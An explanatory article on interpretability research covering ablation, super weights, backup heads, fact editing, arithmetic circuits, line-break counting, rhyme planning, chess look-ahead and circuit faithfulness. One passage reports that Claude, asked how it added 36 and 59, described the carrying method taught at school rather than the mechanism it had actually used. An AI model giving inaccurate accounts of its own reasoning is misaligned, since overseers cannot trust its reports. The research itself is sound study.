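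At least two routes work on 97.2% of inputs, so ablating any one of them would usually change nothing. An experimenter who ablated them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

The result depends heavily on the routes failing independently. If something about the prompt, such as a misspelled name, disabled all three routes at once on 1% of inputs, the failure rate would rise to about 1.1%, and that one cause would account for 91% of failures. Routes through a neural network start from the same prompt, so shared causes are probably common. Most failures might therefore have a single explanation even when the routes are parallel.

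### What damage can reveal

Neuroscientists have long drawn conclusions about the brain from lesions (areas of damage). If patients with damage to one area can no longer speak fluently, that area is probably necessary for fluent speech. The evidence is stronger if damage to one area impairs speech but not face recognition, and damage to another does the opposite, because one task being harder can't explain both results. But this shows only that the two abilities depend on partly different areas, not how either works.

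The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the problem in 1961 with a radio. Removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. The damaged radio's behavior depends on all the remaining parts.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesions and other neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it. They then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game.

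Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that the last group includes a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add numbers, and are not specific to any game. They think lesions would have revealed more if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Circuit researchers come closer to this when they test a model on one narrow task, but even choosing between "Mary" and "John" draws on a great deal of general knowledge about English.

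Philosophers of medicine have disagreed about a related question, whether a disease is best understood as a normal mechanism with something broken in it. Mauro Nervi argued in 2010 that pathological mechanisms deserve to be studied in their own right, and Sara Moghaddam-Taaheri defended the broken-mechanism view against Nervi in 2011. The broken-mechanism view suits the error about Karpathy, which makes sense only once we know that familiar names normally suppress the "can't answer" features. If most failures are like this, explaining them requires explaining at least part of how the model succeeds. Nervi's view would suit errors in which the model does something that plays no part in its right answers, much as a tumour grows its own blood supply in addition to disrupting normal functions.

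### Parameters that a model can't do without

Some language models have individual parameters that resemble the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing as few as one parameter can destroy a model's ability to produce text. The model's accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose about a thousandfold. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

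Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of this research, lists between one and six super weights in each of nine models. They are in the feed-forward layers, usually early in the network. A super weight produces an extremely large activation that persists through the later layers regardless of the prompt and makes very common words such as "the" less likely. Removing the super weight makes these words much more likely and meaningful words less likely.

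This explains the collapse fairly well, but not how the intact model chooses among the meaningful words.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using the locations Yu and colleagues had published. The accuracies below are for four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score about 25%.

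| Model | Parameters removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose 4,400-fold. A model that can barely predict text may still be able to pick the least bad of four answers, so how essential a parameter seems depends on the test.

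In five other models, removing the largest parameters had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that super weights are not universal, but they chose these parameters by size. Yu and colleagues instead looked for the unusual activations that super weights cause, so Subramanian and colleagues may have missed super weights in the five models.

The team also tried to improve the OLMo models by training only the parameters that seemed most important. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of these, accuracy fell to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the same layers raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though this was a single run. The paper calls the chosen parameters super weights, but Apple lists only two in OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the smallest set of 100 must have been something else. The experiment still suggests that training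 the parameters that stand out in a finished model can be a poor way to improve it.

Newer designs may have larger essential parts. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, but process each token with only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small group of experts plays a pivotal role in producing the output.

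### Locating what a model has newly learned

Skills can also look localized when researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) introduces a test called grafting. Researchers choose a region, meaning any subset of the parameters, and copy the fine-tuned values in that region into the original model:

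*grafted parameter = fine-tuned value inside the region, original value outside it*

If fine-tuning changed a model's three parameters from 2, 5 and 1 to 2.1, 5.8 and 1, grafting only the second would give 2, 5.8 and 1. The grafted region is a good location for the skill if it is tiny and the grafted model does nearly as well as the fine-tuned one.

Unlike a lesion, this test can show that a small set of changes is enough to add a skill to the original model. But the original model is the baseline, so the region contains only what fine-tuning added. A model fine-tuned to sort film reviews into positive and negative still uses its earlier ability to read English, which may be spread over the whole network.

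### Parts that take over from one another

Removing a part can also do less damage than expected. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the backup name mover heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how much each of the other layers directly added to the answer's logit before and after the replacement.

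Disabling an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the logit of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, where this "Hydra effect" was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout produced backup heads, but this model developed them without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally disrupt parts of a network, which would favour networks that keep working despite the disruption.

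Backup makes a skill more like the three parallel routes, but it may not prevent ordinary errors. No layer goes missing in normal use, and a backup head that responds to ablation might not respond when another head gives a plausible but wrong output.

Layers also counteract one another in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add at each token. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, neighbouring layers tended to have a negative similarity, about −0.2 on average, while layers further apart did not. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

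The team changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of that correction, so the damage may understate how much the layer normally adds. Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as one layer adding several candidate features and the next removing those that don't fit. If they are right, a correct answer may depend partly on the removal of a wrong candidate, which attribution would be likely to miss because it would leave little trace in the final vector.

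### Finding a fact and changing it

If a fact is localized, the obvious place to change it is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. Researchers add random noise to the name in the prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activity in a few layers at a time. The more the probability of the right answer recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry. In one example, noise reduced the probability the model gave to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 92% to 0.1%.

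They then used ROME, an editing method, to change a single layer's parameters so that the model would give a false answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. At layer 6, where people normally use ROME, the edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). There was almost no relationship in most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

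ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

Each of the original edits deliberately created a failure, and the researchers could create it in almost any layer. An edit in one location can therefore cause a failure even if the fact isn't stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. They think causal tracing shows where a model carries information, which may not be the best place to intervene. The study tested only two fairly small models on short factual prompts, but the same doubt applies to the hallucination neurons, which predict errors, because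 silencing them did not make Gemma 3 4B more accurate.

### A skill made of rough rules

The most detailed evidence on how a skill relates to its failures comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of their results are for Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer Meta model that treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token.

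They began with activation patching on 100 prompts per operation that the model answered correctly, covering all four operations. Few attention heads mattered. Three of them serve all four operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operation or the second number) to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward layers do most of the remaining computation. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit.

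To find out where the answer appears, the team trained simple classifiers to read it from the model's activity. The classifiers were accurate only at the end of the prompt and only from layer 16 onwards. The team then patched individual neurons in these later layers and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. Nearly half of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

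Most of these neurons follow rough rules, or heuristics. One is highly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to the last digit of a number, or to its remainder after division by a small number such as 3. No single rule is enough to do a subtraction, but several together can single out an answer. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 of these leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Real neurons are less tidy than in this example, and they add to logits rather than ruling numbers out.

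An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule applied to at least 60% of the prompts that the neuron promoted most strongly. The researchers had written the rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the categories may reflect human concepts more than the model's own.

They tested the rules by ablation. Silencing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and generally reduced it less on other prompts. Accuracy fell no further because each prompt relies on several rules and some neurons fail to activate on prompts that fit their rule. The team then used the numbers in each prompt to predict which neurons would matter. Silencing those neurons did far more damage than silencing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.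 The rules therefore help produce right answers, but no single rule is responsible for them.

Nikankin and colleagues then asked why the model sometimes gets sums wrong, and compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so the errors didn't come from having too few rules that covered those prompts. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower on those prompts.

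In this case the failure seems to be as distributed as the skill. An invented example shows why such an error may have no single location. Suppose that ten neurons normally add 1 point each to the right answer, for a total of 10, and that the best wrong answer has 9. On a difficult prompt, each neuron adds only 0.85, so the right answer gets 8.5 and loses. It would win again only if at least four of the neurons returned to full strength.

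The evidence about errors is much weaker than the evidence about right answers. The sample and the difference were both small. The researchers measured support for the correct answer but not for the wrong answer that beat it, and they did not test whether increasing support for the correct answer fixed the errors. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications, so unless the researchers matched the prompts it got right and wrong by operation, the ones it got wrong would have included more of the harder problems. Still, weak combined support would help to explain why Tan and colleagues could seldom identify the cause of a mathematical error, even though these errors had a clear foil.

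### Telling the arrangements apart

Whether failures are more localized than successes therefore depends on whether the parts are in series or in parallel, and one model can contain both arrangements. In Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, the three general attention heads are roughly in series with the neurons, because each head supplies something the calculation needs. An error would have a single location if the head that copies the second number failed, but it would be spread across the neurons if that head worked and they gave the correct answer too little support.

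Correcting an error by changing one component does not show which kind of error it was. When all three parallel routes have failed, repairing any one of them restores the right answer, so a researcher who stopped at the first successful repair would call the failure localized even though it required all three to fail. To identify the kind of error, she would also have to repair the other components, one at a time, using activity from a similar prompt that the model got right. If only one repair works, the parts are probably in series. If several work separately, there are probably parallel routes. If repairs work only in combination, the error is probably more like those in arithmetic.

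The number of combinations to test grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing only the heads in the IOI circuit would probably not be enough, because the circuit reproduces so few of the model's mistakes that heads outside it probably contribute to many of them. Most searches start with single components, so they find localized failures first and may never find distributed ones. The failures that researchers have explained will therefore tend to be localized, even if most failures are not.

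## Which successes have been explained, and how completely?

Researchers have also been selective about which right answers they explain. Their most complete explanation is of a small network that does a single kind of sum. Others partly explain how a commercial language model adds, wraps text and writes rhymes, and how a chess network chooses its moves. Explanations of harder abilities are generally less complete.

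### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 8 + 7 makes 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model quickly memorized those pairs but kept failing on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

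The trained network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. They add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract the 12, because 450° and 90° have the same sine and cosine. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with arranging the numbers along a straight line, as on a slide rule.

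The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it can't simply add the angles. It uses a formula from school trigonometry:

*cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B*

For 240° and 210°, the product of the cosines and the product of the sines are both 0.433. The cosine of the total is the difference between them, which is 0. A similar formula gives a sine of 1. The only angle on the circle with that sine and cosine is 90°.

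To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. In the example, 3 o'clock has no gap and scores 1, while 4 o'clock is 30° away and scores 0.87. On a 113-hour clock, neighbouring numbers would be only about 3° apart, so their scores would be almost equal. The network avoids this problem by using several dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose the 12-hour clock had a second dial on which each hour was worth 150°. On that dial, 3 o'clock would still score 1, but 4 o'clock would score −0.87, cancelling its score on the first dial. The next-highest combined score would be 1, for both 1 and 5 o'clock, compared with 2 for the right answer.

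The real network uses five speeds. Adding 1 to a number turns the five dials by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a full circle. The logit for a candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is approximately a weighted total over the dials:

*logit(c) ≈ sum of weight × cos(speed × (a + b − c))*

If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

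This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits across all pairs of numbers. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five speeds from the logits, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. They also replaced 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons with simple formulas without changing the network's accuracy. When they removed the part of the neurons' output that feeds the five dials, the network did worse than an even guess among all 113 numbers.

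This explains the whole skill, because the researchers could check the account on every possible input. They also explained how training produced the mechanism. The dials formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. Accuracy jumped only afterward, when the network lost its memorized answers. Training included a penalty on large parameters, which favored the dials because they solve the task with smaller parameters than memorization does. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never generalized.

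*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. That is nearly right for this network, although 79 neurons did not fit the formulas well, and a good approximation does not prove that the mechanism always gives the right answer. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that they could not predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

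The explanation also doesn't automatically apply to other networks trained on the same sums. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks learn a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry outside language-style transformers, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

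Earlier researchers used the mathematics of addition to analyse networks trained on modular multiplication. The networks seemed to use every speed at once, which suggested an algorithm that people could hardly interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* found a simpler mechanism by writing each number other than zero as a power of some fixed number, so that multiplying only requires adding exponents. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network again uses only a few speeds.

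### Parallel routes in Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned arithmetic from ordinary text rather than from a table of sums. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, as a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This combination resembles the rough rules in Llama 3 8B.

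The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorized addition table. It is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a column of astronomical measurements in which one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that this period would end at minute 45. The feature is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

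So the same small mechanism helps explain right answers in very different settings. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition or picks out the numbers to add, which may well be the harder part of the skill. They leave this to future work.

Asking the model doesn't help explain how it adds. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The answer described the method that people learn at school, which presumably appeared many times in Claude's training data, rather than the one Claude had used.

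The correct answers that the team studied often came from parallel routes. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model produced "Austin" partly in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and partly through a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the two-step route can determine the output. In the Michael Jordan example, one route from features for Jordan and another from the word "sport" both favoured "Basketball".

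### Knowing when to start a new line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where each line ends from a sequence of tokens, without seeing the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

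To get this right, the model needs the length of the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. It represents the current line's length as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. This keeps 150 different lengths distinguishable without extreme values, whereas a single quantity that grew with every character would have to become very large. The six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the model's average activity across the 150 lengths. Ten features mark overlapping stretches of the curve. One is active when the line has between about 35 and 55 characters.

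The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a second curve. Certain attention heads rotate the two curves relative to each other so that each current line length lines up with a slightly greater width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head may give much the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish such cases.

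Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average activity and tested it on real text. It would rank a place where the line should break above one where it should not 91% of the time.

The researchers then tested the account by changing the model's activity. When they ablated the six dimensions that carry the line's length, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions hardly changed. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activity for 42 characters and added the average for another length, which changed whether the model started a new line even though the text was the same. They also designed "visual illusions", sequences of characters that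 divert the attention heads from counting and disrupt the model's tracking of position. As in the study of "Mary" and "John", explaining the success helped researchers produce failures.

This is probably the fullest account of a natural skill in a commercial model, but it has gaps. The team explained character counting using only the attention heads in the first two layers, because attention affects the count four times as much as the feed-forward layers do. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads across both layers account for 97%. The study also takes the next word as given, so it doesn't explain why the model was about to write "aluminum", only why the word goes on a new line.

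Gurnee and colleagues first tried patching and training classifiers without an attribution graph, and made little progress. They realized that they had been looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They warn that their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and would be hard to use on concepts that nobody can place on a numerical scale. They also suspect that the mechanism is so clear because the model is so good at this task. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, an online write-up, reports similar features for line position in open-weight models, but the features' automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

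### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet has no single correct second line, but the line has to rhyme and make sense. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

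These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features made comparisons more likely, which helps explain why the model wrote "like". When the team suppressed those features, the wording changed to suit "habit". Steering the model away from both words and towards "green" worked only at the line-break token.

In a broader test, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model wrote a line that ended with the chosen word. After one first line about moonlight, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" when they added the "green" feature, and about a white rabbit when they added the "rabbit" feature.

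The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute network may have no features for some of the planned words. The experiments explain much more about how a planned word shapes the line than about how the model chooses between its candidates. Still, they give good evidence of planning, which is a surprising ability in a model that produces one token at a time.

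### How often attribution graphs give an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts, though they say the share is hard to quantify. Their published examples all come from that quarter, and even for those, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

No separate figures are given for right and wrong answers. When the method works, an experienced user may spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within an hour or two, though checking it takes longer.

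Many of the gaps come from the substitute network, which copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. The graphs can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, a graph can show that the model copied the letter next to 1945. It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, which is what most people would want explained.

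Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. In the graph for one deliberately garbled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the words of the request were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Because the graphs normally include only active features, they leave out those the model has suppressed, such as the "can't answer" features in the Jordan example.

Newer methods address some of this. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which looks for the signals that cause an attention head to attend where it does, without a substitute network.

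### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest neural chess engines, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network that proposes moves, which plays at a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess without the search. They wanted to know whether the network looks ahead to future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position.

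The Leela chess network has 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could check whether information about a move was stored on the square where the piece lands. From 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, they discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not need look-ahead, and those that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

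In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook move comes two turns later.

To test this, the team made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activity from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares that weren't directly involved averaged only 0.55.

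One attention head in the chess network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Every head has 4,096 attention values, one for each pair of squares. Setting the single value that links these two squares to zero had a much larger effect than setting all the other 4,095 to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, that change would have lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple classifier also identified the best third move from the network's activity 92% of the time.

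These tests establish that Leela represents and uses future moves. They don't explain how it works out which moves are good, why the opponent's reply seems to matter so little, or how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. The choice of puzzles may also have made the effect look stronger. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other 17% of the chosen puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but the importance of future moves varied a lot between sets of puzzles.

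Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela failed, since they had no reason to expect the best line of play to appear in its activity. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined some of those failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They computed which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped at each earlier layer, and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not.

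The signs of look-ahead also appeared in these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela chose a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network away from its late bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Look-ahead is therefore part of how Leela finds a winning move, but it doesn't ensure that Leela plays it. An explanation of the success also has to include what keeps this bias from overriding the winning move.

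### Other games and human pupils

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found evidence of planning in networks that play it. One, by Taufeeque and colleagues, found that a network stores the directions in which it will push boxes at the relevant places on the board, and extends these paths both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This goes further than the chess work because it describes how the network constructs a plan as well as where it stores it. Sokoban also has much simpler rules than chess.

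Lisa Schut and colleagues also tested explanations of chess skill on people. They showed four grandmasters examples of AlphaZero's chess concepts, and the players then did better on new positions that used the same concepts. Four people is a very small sample, but the experiment judged explanations by an unusual standard, which is whether someone can use them to play better. An explanation could meet that standard by teaching a grandmaster when to make a strange-looking move, even if nobody knew how AlphaZero calculates the concept.

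### What the explained successes have in common

All these studies use an output small enough to locate, and nearly all had something definite to compare it with.

| Success | Output studied | What researchers could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One number | All 12,769 right answers |
| Addition in Claude | One number | The sum of any two numbers |
| Line breaks | A new line or the next word | Exact character counts |
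| Rhyming | The last word of a line and the words leading to it | Words that rhyme |
| Chess | One move | The best line of play for each puzzle |

A known algorithm makes the search much easier. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people already know how to write chess programs, so they knew what kind of reasoning to look for. But a known algorithm isn't essential. Claude doesn't add by the method taught at school, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it plans rhymes when they had expected something else. Being able to calculate the intermediate quantities, such as the last digit of a sum or the number of characters in a line, seems to matter more, because researchers can then look for them inside the model. Nobody knows what the corresponding quantities would be for a persuasive essay.

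Surprise probably has more effect on which successes researchers choose to explain than on how easily they can explain them. It is surprising that a model that writes one token at a time plans its rhymes, and that a chess network without a search program looks ahead. Addition is not surprising, but the explanation of modular addition is the most complete of all.

None of these accounts covers writing a working program, proving a theorem or understanding a video. Lindsey and colleagues' nearest example to programming is a single line of code, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates (4 + 5) × 3. Features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also help to produce the right answer, 27, when other features indicate that the expression continues. This shows how the model can reuse a simple calculation within a longer one, but it leaves out nearly everything a programmer does, such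 as deciding what to calculate.

Explaining skills of that size may take more than extra time with the same methods. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Bai and colleagues note that researchers often identify a mechanism in one model and one task, and that whether such findings generalize remains a central open question. Writing a program also involves many decisions that depend on one another, so even a good explanation of every token might not explain why the finished program works.

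## Does a circuit that reproduces right answers also reproduce wrong ones?

A circuit is supposed to explain a model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones. If GPT-2 small ends a sentence with "John" when the right answer is "Mary", an accurate circuit should also produce "John". Zhang and colleagues checked this for two published circuits and for others found by automatic methods. Most of them reproduced the model's right answers far more often than its wrong ones, which is the reverse of what we would expect if failures were easier to explain.

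### Two kinds of agreement

For each prompt, the researchers drew up a short list of candidate answers and counted the candidate with the highest logit as the choice, both for the model and for the circuit. They then separated the prompts that the full model got right from those it got wrong, and calculated a figure for each group:

*correct agreement = share of the model's right answers for which the circuit gives the same answer*

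*error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer*

In the IOI task, the only candidates are the two names, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must have given the right answer. The manual circuit for "Mary" has an error agreement of 15.2%, so it gave the right name in 84.8% of the sentences that GPT-2 small got wrong. Random guessing would have reproduced about half of the errors. On these sentences, the circuit is therefore consistently better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain.

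### What an average can hide

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of the team's 100,000 test sentences. A circuit that always gave the right name would reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model 99.1% of the time. The manual circuit does slightly worse, agreeing with the model about 98.8% of the time.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit that is faithful across a set of prompts is also faithful on any subset, within the same tolerance. This holds if the tolerance applies to each prompt, but not if it applies to the average. If a circuit disagrees with the model on a share *d* of all prompts, it could disagree on as much as *d*/*p* of a subset that makes up a share *p* of them, up to a maximum of 100%. For the manual circuit, *d* is about 1.2% and the errors make up 0.9% of the sentences, so the circuit could disagree with the model on every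 error and still have the same overall figure.

Faithfulness scores usually have the same weakness because they compare average logit differences. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, the manual circuit scores 0.956. Wang and colleagues had already tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name mover heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their complete circuit differed by 0.46. Yet it was easier to show that the simpler circuit had left something out. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness can also be higher for the worse of two equally large circuits from the same automatic method. In one group of such cases, choosing the circuit with the higher score lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

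A circuit's faithfulness score can go up when it corrects the model's mistake. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice marketing test, scored as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The model got the question wrong, with a score of −0.04. It scored −0.16 on a version of the question with the key information removed, and a small circuit scored +0.10 on the original. The usual formula divides the circuit's gain over −0.16 (0.26) by the model's gain (0.12). The resulting faithfulness is more than 2, although 1 is supposed to be a perfect match. Wu and Barez's own measure penalizes a circuit for overshooting the model as well as for falling short, and gives this one 0.

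### The results for "Mary" and "John"

Zhang and colleagues tested the manual circuit and three that automatic methods produced. ACDC removes connections one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. These are the results when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity.

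| Circuit | Faithfulness score | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

In these tests, the automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, whether or not the model's first choice was correct. But the model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used to find the circuits, so a method could ignore those errors with little effect on the overall match.

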